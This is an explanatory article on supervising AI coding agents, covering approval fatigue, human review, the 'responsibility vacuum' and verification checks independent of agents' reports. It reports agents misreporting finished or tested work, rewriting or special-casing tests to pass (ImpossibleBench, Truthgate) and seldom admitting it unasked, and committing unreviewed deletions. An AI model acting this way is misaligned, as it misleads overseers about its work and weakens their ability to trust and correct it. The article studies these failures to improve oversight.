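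How much autonomy developers granted depended much more on the developer than on the activity. Differences between developers accounted for 27.6% of the variation in autonomy ratings, compared with 2.1% for differences between activities such as testing and planning. Developers who gave agents more autonomy did not make up for it by reviewing actions more closely before approving them or by using more safeguards. In 48 of 77 combinations of activity and action type, they approved actions without close review more often.

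Developers who knew about the risks weren't more cautious. Among those who knew of at least one security or privacy incident or bad practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of the others. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Hearing about accidents probably doesn't make developers careless. They may instead rely on watching the agent and interrupting it, as 57% of all respondents said they did, but the survey doesn't show whether this explains the gap.

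The 64% is self-reported, and approving a familiar, harmless command at a glance can be sensible. The survey also didn't cover allowlists, which let developers approve certain actions in advance. So the figure measures habit and can't be read as a rate of mistakes.

### Why people stop reading the requests

Salerno and colleagues followed their interviews with a survey of 115 practitioners, 107 of whom answered the questions about permissions. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% skimmed them and 21% approved by default (respondents could choose more than one answer). A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee explained the temptation to stop looking: "every 10 seconds I have to click something". Most respondents (77%) looked harder at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges.

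They also cite a figure that Claude Code users approve 93% of permission prompts. That alone doesn't prove inattention, because most requests may deserve approval. It does mean that a developer who approves every prompt will nearly always make the same choice as a careful one, and will get little warning when a request should be refused.

Approval requests can make supervision harder when they are too frequent or leave out what a command will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and attributes 105 of them partly to the user's review. In 80 of those, the user had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effects on the files. For example, a developer who approves a routine-looking request to run a project's setup script authorizes whatever code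 the script contains.

Developers can reduce the number of permission prompts by letting the agent act freely inside a sandbox. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), Anthropic reports that this cuts Claude Code's prompts by 84%. The protection then depends on whether someone has configured the sandbox correctly.

Developers can also write rules in advance, but the early evidence for this is discouraging. Salerno and colleagues describe an experiment by Yan in which 113 participants supervised a simulated day of agent actions. Rules that participants wrote themselves blocked fewer overreaching actions than either asking them about each action or having a model review it. Participants had set most of their rules to "ask", so the decisions came back to them later, and they explicitly approved most of the overreach.

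### Hedwig: adjusting autonomy to the developer

A third idea is to learn from the developer's decisions which requests are worth an interruption. *Hedwig* (Shukla, Feng and colleagues, 2026) began with a survey of 21 software engineers, nearly all with at least eight years of programming experience. Thirteen worried about subtle bugs that pass review, and twelve about losing their understanding of the code. Eleven wanted the agent to check in at key milestones, and two others wanted it to check in only when something risky or unexpected came up.

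Hedwig is a coding agent that runs in the terminal on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. Ordinary software outside the model enforces its hard constraints, such as never writing to the production configuration, so the model's reasoning can't override them. Softer guidance, such as reusing existing helper functions, goes into the model's prompt when relevant.

For everything in between, Hedwig uses a small statistical model, a logistic regression with 13 inputs. These include the size of the change, how much of the project it could affect, whether it touches security, how often the developer has approved or denied similar actions, and the language model's stated confidence. The regression produces a score between 0 and 1. In the published example, an action above 0.90 goes ahead silently, one between 0.20 and 0.90 goes ahead with a note for later inspection, and one below 0.20 makes Hedwig stop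 and ask the developer. Each decision by the developer adjusts the weights, which the developer can inspect. The developer can also withdraw trust for one topic without resetting the rest.

The researchers tested this without real users. They invented two developers, one cautious and one permissive, wrote 20 decisions for each, and trained Hedwig on them. Hedwig then carried out two small programming tasks with 11 write operations in total. For comparison, Claude Code did the same tasks with each developer's preferences in its instruction file, and once with no preferences. Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, judged which operations deserved a check-in. It chose four for the cautious developer and none for the permissive one.

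| Simulated developer | System | Needed check-ins made | Unneeded check-ins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | Hedwig | 4 of 4 | 2 |
| Cautious | Claude Code with written preferences | 2 of 4 | 0 |
| Cautious | Claude Code without preferences | 0 of 4 | 0 |
| Permissive | Hedwig | none needed | 4 |
| Permissive | Claude Code with written preferences | none needed | 0 |

The two check-ins that Claude Code missed were for changes to function signatures (the inputs that a function expects), even though its instructions told it to ask about exactly those. This is a reason to be cautious about relying on written preferences alone. The counts are very small and come from one run per condition, and Hedwig had training data that Claude Code lacked. They also leave out Claude Code's standard permission prompts, because those don't depend on the developer's preferences.

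A deeper problem is that Hedwig treats approvals as evidence of trust. Salerno and colleagues advise against this because repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than preference. A tired developer who clicks through 30 requests would train Hedwig to stop requesting approval. Hedwig also records how carefully the developer reviews changes, which might help, but nobody has tested this. In all three of the researchers' simulated profiles (there was also a mixed one), training made the model's stated confidence count more strongly towards automatic approval. But that confidence is also a self-report, and in the earlier examples, agents that falsely reported completion were often quite confident. This would matter even more with sub-agents, which Hedwig doesn't yet support.

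### Frequent interruptions or milestones

The strongest case for checking before the end comes from Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*. In a first study, they watched eight people supervise agents on everyday computer tasks such as booking trips and processing invoices. People typically went through the history from the start to find an error, corrected the faulty step and had the agent redo everything after it. If the agent goes wrong at step 5 of a 30-step task, it has to redo 26 steps when the user checks only at the end, but six when the user checks after step 10.

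From this pattern, the researchers built a model that places checkpoints where they should save the most time, weighing the time each check takes against the expected time spent redoing work. They tested it with 48 people, each of whom tried both the checkpoints and a single check at the end. Checkpoints reduced completion time by 13.54%, and 39 of the 48 preferred them. The experiment shows that checking only at the end is too late, but it doesn't establish how much checking is too much, because it had no condition in which people confirmed every step. One person in the first study would rather have done the whole task alone than check each step.

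Checking at milestones seems the better default for catching work that is heading in the wrong direction, which Wu and colleagues found to be the main reason developers step in. Their respondents also mostly wanted to hear from the agent at such points; 57%, for example, wanted it to pause when instructions were ambiguous. The plan or diff available at a milestone shows where the work is heading much better than a single command does. Each check also takes attention, and 58% of respondents already found it very or extremely demanding to track changes across files, sessions or agents.

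If an agent deletes customer data or changes the live service, a review at the next milestone comes too late. Interrupting the developer just before such actions is justified, and 65% of respondents wanted an interruption before changes to critical, production or security-sensitive code. Developers are more likely to read these requests properly if they have fewer harmless ones to answer. This suggests approving reversible work inside a sandbox automatically, setting hard limits on what an agent must never do, and asking the developer before the few remaining actions.

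Approving every command in the refund job would not have helped, because each edit and test run was harmless. The developer could have caught the fault at a milestone before the workers started if they had opened the full assignments and not just the one-line descriptions. The person who had made the missing remark was the most likely to notice its absence.

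## Reviewing finished work by hand

If the shop's developer misses the refund flaw while the workers are running, reviewing the pull request is the last chance to find it before a customer does. By then the developer has the original request, the diff, the workers' reports and a program that runs. The reports are the quickest to read but the least reliable, so a careful reviewer leaves them until later.

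### Checking one result

The reviewer first writes down what the change must do, using the original request and any later conversation. The worker's assignment is a poor substitute because it may already omit a requirement. For the refund function, the note might read: "All refunds on an order together must not exceed what the customer paid, and customers often return items one at a time." After writing that, the reviewer will probably think to test two refunds on one order. Requirements also change during a job, and Thoughtworks, a software consultancy, warns that an agent that condenses its own history may keep the early plan, lose a later correction and report that it has finished the outdated plan.

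The next step is to read the diff, before the worker's summary. The summary covers what the worker considered, so a reviewer who starts there may look only in those places. Even the list of changed files can reveal a serious fault. Karakun (2026) described an incident in which Claude used an option that leaves time to inspect a change before committing it, then committed without looking. The commands succeeded, but they removed 151 files from one repository and 723 from another. A one-line command would have listed the deletions beforehand. Claude later restored both repositories. *Agentic Code Review* (Osmani, 2026) recommends reading the changed tests before the changed code, because an agent that breaks something may rewrite the test to expect the broken behaviour.

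Now the reviewer can read the report and compare each claim with the record. In *The AI agent that deleted 474 of my files was right* (2026), a developer described doing this after an agent cleaned up a folder of notes. The developer found no discrepancies after counting the deletions in the commit, checking that four of the files the agent claimed to have kept were still there, and comparing eight rows of a new spreadsheet with the original notes.

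Checking a claim sometimes requires reading more than the code it refers to. In one case that Yang and colleagues collected, an agent reported that a program now left certain saved sessions out of a list. The diff contained a filter, and the tests passed. But under one common condition the program returned before it collected the sessions to exclude, so the filter removed nothing. A reviewer had to follow the code from the start of the routine to see this.

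Then the reviewer runs the changed feature, because it can be broken even when the tests pass. *Babysitting the Agent* (Meiklejohn, 2026) describes an agent's redesign of the festival pages in a social app for live music. The test suite showed 543 passes and no failures, and the screenshots looked fine, so Meiklejohn merged the change. On the live site, the main image was a black rectangle and the cards on the index page didn't respond to clicks. It took five more pull requests to complete the redesign. In his log of notable agent failures, 11 of 22 in one week and 16 of 34 in the next were cases where the agent claimed that something worked and he found that it didn't. These are shares of logged failures at one small project, so they don't show how often the agent's work was sound.

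The last step is to look for what is missing, which is the hardest because nothing on the page points to it. *I told a sub-agent to check before committing. Minutes later, I didn't* (2026), by the developer with the 474 files, describes a report of 911 tests passed, 29 skipped and none failed. The change was meant to stop one customer's workspace from reading another's data. The only test of that protection was skipped because it needed a live database, and it failed when it was finally run. The developer found out because the worker had reported that it hadn't checked against a live database and had named the command that would do so. If an orchestrator had shortened the report to "tests pass", it would have removed the only warning.

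When several agents share a job, a reviewer who reads their reports one at a time can miss a task that none of them did. The same developer once had eight agents convert eight repositories. Each reported its own work accurately, but none had updated the shared progress list, because each had left it to the others.

These accounts are individual experiences, mostly from people working alone, and people write about the checks that taught them something. They show that each step can expose a fault that the others miss, but not how often. They also show how easily people skip a step. In the second account, the developer warned a sub-agent to check what was already staged before committing. Minutes later, the developer added two files and committed without checking, and the commit also included 32 files that other agents had staged.

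### When changes outnumber reviewers

A developer can follow this procedure for a few changes a day. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence of what happens at higher volumes. It examines a mid-sized software company whose technology chief asked engineers in June 2025 to double their merged pull requests within a year. The company paid for unlimited use of AI coding tools. The study covers 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026.

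| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Median size of a pull request, in lines | 35 | 61 |
| Pull requests that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a reviewer's written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Pull requests that an AI tool reviewed | about 19% | about 84% |
| Pull requests merged | 91% | 85% |

Output per developer reached 2.09 times the baseline, but not all of the increase came from AI. The researchers compared developers with their own earlier output and with colleagues in the same month, which gave a more cautious estimate of 1.46 times. Even that figure is uncertain because developers chose when to start using the tools.

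The total number of pull requests matters more for reviewers. The company's pull requests grew to 3.1 times the baseline while the number of people reviewing them grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved roughly twice as many without comment. If the percentages and the growth in volume share a baseline, the number of pull requests that no person reviewed rose about ninefold.

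He and colleagues checked whether code quality fell by looking at reverts, which are pull requests that undo an earlier change. The share of pull requests that were reverts declined slightly across the company, and individual developers' shares didn't rise after they adopted AI. Developers were also no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the two weeks after an AI-written change merged. This is fairly good evidence that the company did not start merging large amounts of code so bad that people had to remove it.

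It is much weaker evidence that the code was as good as before. A revert happens only if someone notices a fault, traces it to a particular change and decides to undo that change rather than repair it. If the shop discovered the refund flaw, the developer would almost certainly fix the faulty line without reverting the whole change. The share of reverts can also stay flat while the number of faults grows. At April 2026 levels of AI use, reverts per developer were 1.4 times as frequent as before, all pull requests 1.8 times, new features 2.1 times and bug fixes 2.6 times. The extra fixes may have repaired old faults or new ones, and the researchers had no issue records to show which. They acknowledge that reverts and quick fixes miss many defects, outages and maintenance problems.

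The merge rate reveals even less, because a less demanding reviewer also merges more.

Figures from Faros AI, which sells software to measure engineering teams, are worse. Osmani cites its data on 22,000 developers, in which incidents per pull request rose by 242.7% as teams moved from low to high AI use. Faros has a commercial interest in such findings, but incidents are closer than reverts to what customers experience. Both sets of figures can be right, because a team can have more incidents and fix nearly all of them without reverting anything.

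### Auditing a sample

A developer who can't check every report can check a few at random. Suppose that a share *p* of all reports is faulty. One randomly chosen report is then sound with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* of them are all sound with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance that the sample contains at least one faulty report is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

At the 37.24% rate that Yang and colleagues measured, a sample of five reports has about a 90% chance (1 − 0.6276^5) of including at least one faulty report. If only 2% of reports are faulty, the chance is about 10% (1 − 0.98^5).

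| Share of reports that are faulty | 5 checked | 20 checked | 50 checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 37.24% | 90% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 10% | 41% | 88% | 99% |
| 2% | 10% | 33% | 64% |

If 2% of reports are faulty, the developer would have to check 149 of them for a 95% chance of finding a faulty one. A small sample therefore exposes common faults quickly but usually misses rare ones.

The formula assumes that the reviewer recognizes every faulty report in the sample. If 37.24% of reports are faulty, a reviewer who reads five but recognizes only half of the faulty ones has a 64% chance of finding at least one, instead of 90%. The formula also requires a random sample from many jobs, because faults within one job probably cluster.

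Finding no faults in a small sample is weak evidence that the other reports are sound. Even if 45% of reports were faulty, five chosen at random would all be sound about one time in 20. When a sample does turn up faults, the developer can fix only the ones found. If 37 of 100 reports were faulty, a sample of five would contain about two of them, leaving about 35 undetected. The developer would know that the workers' reports are unreliable, which is a reason to change the instructions or check many more, but would not know which of the others to distrust.

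A rare fault can do the most damage, so sampling suits only changes where a mistake would do little harm. The shop's developer could sample wording and small layout changes, but should fully review anything that moves money, controls access or deletes data. That includes the refund function, even if 98% of such functions turn out fine. The developer with the 474 files follows a similar rule, giving a worker that only reads a quick plausibility check and one that deletes hundreds of files something close to an audit.

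### Whether people should still read the code

Full review has traditionally meant reading the diff, but developers now disagree about whether to keep doing this. Bronsdon (2026) argues against it in *My Robot Army*, writing, "I don't read code anymore." He defines the task and its constraints. The agent that writes the code inspects its own changes and runs the automated checks, and then models from other companies review the result. A lead agent verifies their findings, reruns everything on the exact final commit and decides whether it is ready to merge. Bronsdon questions the lead agent about exceptions and makes the decisions that need judgment. He argues that people who insist on reading the code slow down both themselves and the agents, and should spend the time on the task, the constraints and the evidence. He exempts truly critical code, such as software that lives depend on.

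Reading code is an inefficient way to find many faults. The black rectangle on Meiklejohn's site came from one badly formatted colour value. A reviewer could easily miss that value in the code, but anyone opening the page would see the rectangle. Willison (2026) argued in August that reviewing every line had never been the most effective way to validate a change. He came to this view reluctantly, having earlier called it "deeply uncomfortable" to develop an intuition for when close review was unnecessary (Willison, 2025).

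In *Vibe coding and agentic engineering are getting closer than I'd like*, Willison (2026) admitted that by May he was no longer reviewing every line, even of production code. He compared the agent to another team in a large company, whose image-resizing service he would use without reading its source unless something went wrong. But he noted that an agent, unlike a team, has no reputation to lose, and that each time it succeeds without his review, he becomes more likely to trust it at the wrong moment.

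Osmani gives the strongest reply, partly because he concedes so much. He agrees that people will no longer read every line, and he has agents sort incoming pull requests by risk on his own projects. He objects to a loop in which one model writes the code, another reviews it and a third approves it. The models may share blind spots and confidently approve the same mistake, leaving nobody who understands the change. Bronsdon uses different model families to reduce this risk, but accepts that they can still make the same mistake. Osmani also argues that a model reviewing the code it is given rarely notices a requirement that nobody wrote down.

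An account on techtrenches.dev describes a chat application that hid its copy, like and dislike buttons from visitors who hadn't logged in. Two review agents defended this because those visitors were only supposed to read. The developer pointed out that copying text changes nothing on the server, whereas a like writes to the database, and had the agent separate the two. Both reviewers had checked whether the code followed the rule without asking whether the rule made sense. The developer had to understand the product to see this, but didn't necessarily have to read every line of code.

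Reading code also maintains a team's shared idea of what the system should do, which evidence about a single change cannot do. ezyang (2025) wants code review to concentrate on this, because a language model has to rediscover the system each time it runs. A team that stops reading may not notice the loss until months later, when something breaks and nobody knows how it works. This matters far less for a solo developer with no users. Osmani discusses one such developer, Kun Chen, who ships about 40 pull requests a day and has largely stopped reviewing code. Chen writes detailed plans beforehand and uses an automated gate before merging. Osmani considers this reasonable for someone working alone on new software, but expects a team with many users to get into trouble by copying it.

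Stannard writes in *Software 2.0* that he rarely reviews the code of a security-critical program that parses shell commands, but he believes most projects lack the properties that make so little review safe.

Whether evidence can replace the diff depends largely on who selected it. Test results and findings cover only what somebody thought to check, while the diff shows every change to the code, including the line that compares each refund with the order's total. A reviewing model that knew the original request might well notice the refund flaw, since the developer had asked that staff never refund more than the customer paid. But the shop's developer can't count on that, and can read one short function in a few minutes. Bronsdon's exception for critical code is sound but probably too narrow. Code also deserves a human reader if a mistake in it would cost customers money or expose their data,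 even when no lives are at risk.

### The responsibility vacuum

Both sides of this dispute assume that a person still makes a real decision somewhere in the process. In *The Responsibility Vacuum*, Romanchuk and Bondar (2026) argue that at high volume nobody makes one, even if a person approves every change. In their notation, *G* is the rate at which agents produce decisions that need approval, and *H* is the rate at which a person can properly verify them. A person has authority over a decision if the organization recognizes them as the one who makes it, and capacity if they can work out, in the time available, what the change does and how it might fail. A responsibility vacuum exists when a decision has taken effect and nobody had both authority and capacity.

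As long as *G* is no greater than *H*, the reviewer can understand each change. As *G* grows, the reviewer has less time for each one. Once the ratio of *G* to *H* passes a threshold that varies by organization, the reviewer no longer has time to understand any change and approves based on signals such as a passing test suite. In the records, this approval looks the same as one that followed an hour of reading. The argument assumes that agents can outpace any fixed number of reviewers, that every decision needs a separate human approval, that nobody is responsible for whole batches, and that the organization values speed over depth. At ten minutes each, one person would have needed about 22 hours a day to review Groth's 662 merged pull requests in five days.

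An orchestrator usually coordinates work without verifying it. Romanchuk and Bondar illustrate the difference with a short invented program that treats a job as complete when the agent's output contains the word "COMPLETE", no tasks remain open, and the agent has confirmed completion at least twice. All three conditions can hold for code that doesn't compile, because they show only that the agent followed the procedure. That is coordination, whereas verification would require someone or something to examine the work itself. Another invented check searches a report for the words "tests: pass", which treats the agent's claim about a test as the test's result. After a failure, the reviewer points to the automated checks, but those checks relied on the agent's report, and the orchestrator confirmed only that the agent said it was finished.

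They also claim that adding automated checks makes the problem worse. A green check mark takes less effort to read than a diff, so a reviewer short of time will read more check marks and fewer diffs, and will gradually become less familiar with the code.

The paper contains no measurements, and part of its conclusion follows from its definitions, because if nobody has time to understand a decision, nobody with authority over it understands it. The open questions are whether real organizations reach that point and, when they do, whether it affects every decision.

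The study by He and colleagues supports the first part of the argument. Output grew much faster than the number of reviewers, and reviewers handled most of the extra load by approving changes without comment. The study fits less well with a sudden collapse of review, because the typical reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month. Careful review continued at the old pace but covered a smaller share of the changes. An approval without comment also doesn't prove that the reviewer understood nothing, since some changes need no comment.

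The collapse also depends on reviewers spreading their time evenly. A reviewer who can properly check ten changes a day but receives 100 could give each a tenth of the attention it needs and understand none of them. The reviewer could instead review the ten riskiest in full. If those ten include every change that is hard to undo, someone with authority still understands each of those changes. Romanchuk and Bondar exclude reversible and low-stakes decisions from their argument, so it allows for this approach, though they treat every merge as a high-stakes decision. Choosing the ten is difficult because a change that looks routine may be risky.

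The claim about automated checks is the least certain. At He and colleagues' company, AI review spread while human review declined, as the argument predicts, but reviewers were also receiving far more pull requests, which alone could explain the decline. Meiklejohn added 52 automated safeguards in 14 days and still opened every finished feature himself. Checks can also save a reviewer time by answering questions the reviewer would otherwise have to investigate. Thoughtworks proposes a short summary beside each diff that links requirements to tests and their results, so the reviewer can see at once which requirements have no test. This would help with the refund function only if the summary listed the requirement about separate returns.

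Romanchuk and Bondar see three options, each with a drawback. An organization can limit the agents' output to what people are able to verify, which gives up some of the speed. It can make a person responsible for a batch or a whole system, accepting that some individual changes will go unread. Or it can accept liability as an organization and let the system approve changes, which leaves no individual responsible for a particular decision. The company that He and colleagues describe moved towards the third option when it began approving some pull requests automatically. A mixture of the first two seems workable for a developer with an orchestrator, who could limit the number of risky changes to what one person can fully review and take responsibility for the rest as a batch, checking random samples to estimate how much of it is faulty.

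## Tests and other checks that do not rely on the worker's word

A developer who fully reviews only the riskiest changes needs another way to find out whether the rest are sound. The workers' reports aren't reliable enough, but the developer can check many of their claims directly against the work. For example, when a worker reports that the tests pass, the harness can run the tests instead of relying on the report.

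Kinnard, in *AI coding agents lie about their work. Outcome-based verification catches it*, describes Swarm Orchestrator, a tool that makes such checks. After a worker finishes, the tool compares the worker's branch with the commit it started from, builds the project, runs the tests and looks for the files the task should have produced. It also searches the worker's transcript for signs of completion, but the build and test results decide whether the branch merges. If a check fails, the tool gives the worker the last 20 lines of the output for its next attempt. Kinnard wrote the tool himself and gives no measurements of how well it works. He agreed with a reader who pointed out that a worker could pass every check with code that does nothing.

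### From the cheapest check to the most expensive

| Check | What it settles | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Commit and branch | Whether the change exists and is where the developer will merge it from | Whether the change is any good |
| Build | Whether the code compiles | Whether the program does the right thing |
| Type checks and static analysis | Whether the code contains certain kinds of mistake, such as text where a number belongs | Whether a valid calculation is the right one |
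| Existing tests | Whether the old behaviour they cover still works | The new feature, and old behaviour without tests |
| Tests the worker never saw | Whether the new code handles those particular cases | Cases that nobody thought of |
| Running the program | Whether the whole product works in the situations tried | Situations that nobody tried |
| Proof | Whether a stated property holds for every permitted input | Whether it is the property the developer needs |

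It makes sense to run the quick checks first, because a change that doesn't build needs no further testing. Looking up a commit takes seconds. In one case, it would have shown that an agent had pushed a merge-conflict fix to the wrong repository after 225 tests passed.

Static analysis inspects code without running it, and its most common form is type checking. The errors a type checker can catch depend on how much the code declares. If the refund form sends euros and the refund function expects cents, the checker accepts the mismatch when both treat the amount as a plain number, but rejects it when the project defines separate types for euros and cents. Even with separate types, the checker would miss the original refund flaw, because comparing a refund with an order's total is a valid comparison of two amounts.

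A new test is useful only if it can fail. To check a test written for a bug fix, the harness can run it on the code from before the change, where it should fail, and then on the changed code, where it should pass. If it passes both times, it is no evidence that the fix works. This check is less useful for new features, because any test of a new function fails before the function exists.

Tests that the worker never saw are stronger evidence, because the worker can't have fitted its code to them. But a hidden test isn't necessarily independent. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Patch correctness in automated program repair*, point out that a test can be based on the same reading of the task that led to the faulty code. For example, a test worker that wasn't told about separate returns would probably write tests for single refunds, whether or not the database worker could see them.

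Running the assembled program takes longer because a person or an evaluator has to start it, put it into a realistic state and use it. Doing this can expose faults that the tests did not cover, such as the black rectangle on Meiklejohn's site.

### Who runs the check, where and on which version

If the worker runs the tests and reports the result, the orchestrator still has only the worker's word. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) describes an experiment with four coding agents. Two of them, Claude Code and Codex, ran the test suite before their final message in all 288 steps of work. A third, OpenCode, once reported that its one test passed when none of the three hidden tests did. Agents may run tests and still choose the wrong ones, so the harness should choose the tests, run them and read the results directly.

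Even then, the code under test can influence the test results. Wu, Feng and colleagues cite an audit of early programs that repaired bugs automatically. Some of the bugs were in the PHP interpreter, the program that runs PHP code. The test setup used the repaired interpreter to help decide whether that interpreter passed its tests, so a bad repair could also make the results wrong.

Running the final tests in a fresh environment, built from the repository alone, shows whether they pass only because of something in the worker's own workspace. The tests may depend on a package the worker installed, a database it started or a file it left behind during the job.

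The test run also has to use the exact version that will be merged. The agent that reported a live service as "deployed and healthy" had a real confirmation, but it was for an older commit. It helps to store each result with its commit, the tests that ran and their outcomes. Otherwise a skipped test can easily be mistaken for a successful one, as happened when the only test of customer data protection was among 29 that were skipped.

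Continuous integration meets most of these conditions, since it normally starts from a clean machine and a known commit. But its instructions are usually stored in the repository, and a worker with write access may be able to change them too.

### Keeping the tests out of the worker's reach

A worker that can edit the tests can make them pass without fixing the code. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) measures this with tasks whose tests no correct solution can pass, so any pass means the agent cheated. Hiding the tests reduced cheating to almost zero, but the agents also did worse on the ordinary versions of the tasks, presumably because they lost useful feedback. Making the tests read-only restored normal performance and prevented edits. This worked especially well for Claude Opus 4.1, which mostly cheated by modifying tests. Read-only tests didn't stop agents from special-casing, which means writing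 code that recognizes a test's input and returns the expected answer.

*Truthgate* (2026) used the same kind of task with three newer Claude 5.5 models, and every cheat that arose without prompting was a special case of this sort. The models always admitted it when asked but almost never mentioned it otherwise. An orchestrator could learn something by asking, though it would again be relying on the worker's word. The referee in that study ran hidden checks outside the agent's reach and kept signed records of the agent's tool calls. A developer can give the worker one set of tests to read and run, and withhold a second set until the end.

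Impossible tasks show what agents do when they can't succeed honestly, but most jobs can be done honestly. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, agents edited test files in 445 of 504 steps, but the tasks had asked for new tests. No agent marked a test to be skipped, and an agent's version of the tests never passed when the original tests failed. So tampering seems rare in ordinary work, at least for these agents. A complete ban on editing tests would have blocked most of those steps. It would be better for the harness to run the original tests from a protected copy and send any change to an existing test to a reviewer.

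### Sound work that tests reject

Protecting the tests doesn't help much if they are wrong. The best evidence on this comes from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects. An agent gets the problem description and the repository and has to write a patch (a proposed change to the code) without seeing the tests. The benchmark then runs tests that came with the developers' own fix. Some fail until the problem is fixed, and others check that existing features still work.

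OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of the benchmark's problems. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each one. At least 59.4% of the problems had serious flaws in their tests or descriptions, which could cause correct solutions to fail. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required particular implementation details. In another 18.8%, they checked for features that the description didn't mention, and the remaining 5.1% had other faults.

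In one problem, the task was to make a diagram tool take account of Python's type annotations. The tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name the description didn't mention, so a correct solution that used any other name failed before the tests could examine it. In another problem, the description covered only one of three bugs that the developers had fixed together, but the tests covered all three.

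OpenAI had picked these 138 problems because its o3 model didn't solve them consistently in 64 attempts, so the group probably contained unusually many bad tests. About 82 of them were flawed, or 16% of the whole benchmark, and the 362 unaudited problems may include more.

When a test requires something the task description leaves out, a worker can pass only by guessing the missing detail or remembering it, however good its work is. In one case, GPT-5.2 recalled a required parameter from the project's release notes that the description hadn't mentioned. An orchestrator that keeps sending work back because of a bad test wastes time and may lead the worker to damage sound code. After repeated failures, someone should compare the test with the requirement.

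### Faulty work that tests accept

Wrong patches can also pass the tests, and this error is harder to notice because nothing fails. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, looked for such errors in patches that three coding tools had written and SWE-bench Verified had accepted. They first ran all of each project's tests, because the benchmark uses only the test files that the developers changed along with their fix. On average, 7.8% of the accepted patches failed.

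They then used differential testing, which runs two versions of a program on the same input and compares the results. Their tool, PatchDiff, finds functions that lead to the changed code and asks a language model for tests that pass with the agent's patch and fail with the developers' fix, or the reverse. It found a difference for 29.6% of the accepted patches.

Two correct programs can handle an unspecified case differently, so Wang and colleagues inspected 77 of the differing patches by hand and judged 28.6% of them certainly wrong. One was meant to fix a geometry library that wrongly reported imaginary coordinates when the user turned off automatic evaluation. The agent disabled the check in that mode, so the library began to accept points that really did have imaginary coordinates. From these results, they estimate that about 11% of all accepted patches were wrong.

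Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) found a higher figure in a successor study, *SWE-ABS*. They wrote stronger tests and ran them on 11,041 accepted patches from the 30 leading agents. The tests rejected 2,184 patches (19.78%), and the top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%. One task involved passing a database password to another program, which accepts only text. The original test used only a text password, so it accepted 25 patches that would fail on a password stored as a number.

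The stronger tests came from two steps. A language model first wrote tests for code that the change could affect, including lines that no test had run. Next, a model wrote plausible but wrong variants of the correct fix that still passed, and then wrote tests to catch them. The second step helped far more. The first set of new tests caught a bad patch in 190 tasks. Covering the missed lines raised that to 198, and using the wrong variants raised it to 251. The refund function shows why. Its six tests all run the faulty line, so a report of test coverage (the share of the code that the tests run) would look excellent. But a variant that compares each refund with what remains on the order would pass the same six tests, which would show that they don't distinguish between the two rules.

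The new tests had errors too. Yu and colleagues found that the tests for 53 of the 500 tasks required details of the developers' own solution, and corrected those tests by hand. Excluding those tasks still leaves 1,683 rejected patches, or about 15%. The 11% and 20% estimates come from different agents and methods, so they don't show that agents became worse.

One test suite can contain both kinds of error. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes a later audit of SWE-bench Pro, which the company had recommended as a replacement. It estimates that about 30% of the 731 tasks are broken, some because their tests are too strict and others because their tests accept incomplete work. OpenAI withdrew the recommendation.

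Passing tests also doesn't mean a project would accept the code. *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), from METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, found that maintainers would reject roughly half of the pull requests that pass the benchmark's tests. According to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, four maintainers of three projects reviewed 296 contributions. The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and, unlike human contributors, had no chance to revise their work after feedback, so the rejection rate is weak evidence of what they could achieve with a reviewer.

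### Parts that pass alone and fail together

When several workers write parts of a product, each part can pass its own tests and the product can still fail. In the mix-up between euros and cents, the interface worker might test its form against a stand-in that accepts euros, while the database worker tests its function with cents. Both sets of tests would pass, but a test of the merged code, from submitting the form to recording the refund, would find the mismatch.

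*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measures how well agents build parts that have to fit together. In each of its 652 tasks, two agents each build a different feature of the same project. They work in separate copies of the project and can message each other. The benchmark then merges their changes and runs the tests for both features on the merged code. A small model settles trivial merge conflicts, such as differences in indentation. The researchers had already written a joint solution for every group of features, so they knew the features were compatible.

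Pairs of agents running GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded about 25% of the time, roughly half as often as a single agent that built both features. The features were equally difficult in both cases, so dividing the work must have caused much of the loss. In a small trial of 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four.

Messages helped the agents avoid editing the same lines, and conflicts became significantly rarer. But the success rate didn't improve significantly, even though some agents spent as much as a fifth of their steps communicating. In one case, two agents agreed on exactly which lines each would edit but never discussed which values their code should use.

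In another case, an agent promised to add a check at particular lines and later reported that it had done so. Its partner relied on the report, but the check was missing from the merged code. The partner couldn't have verified the report because it had no access to the other agent's branch. An orchestrator or harness with access to both branches could have searched for the check before the partner relied on it.

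These results probably exaggerate the problem for a typical job in late 2026. The models are from 2025, and the researchers deliberately chose features whose code overlaps. No agent was in charge, and the agents couldn't repair the merged code after a failed test. An orchestrator can give overlapping work to one worker, set the units and function names before the others start, and send failed code back for repair. It still has to rerun the tests after each merge, because testing one branch alone doesn't show whether it works when combined with the next.

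### Proving a property with VERDICT

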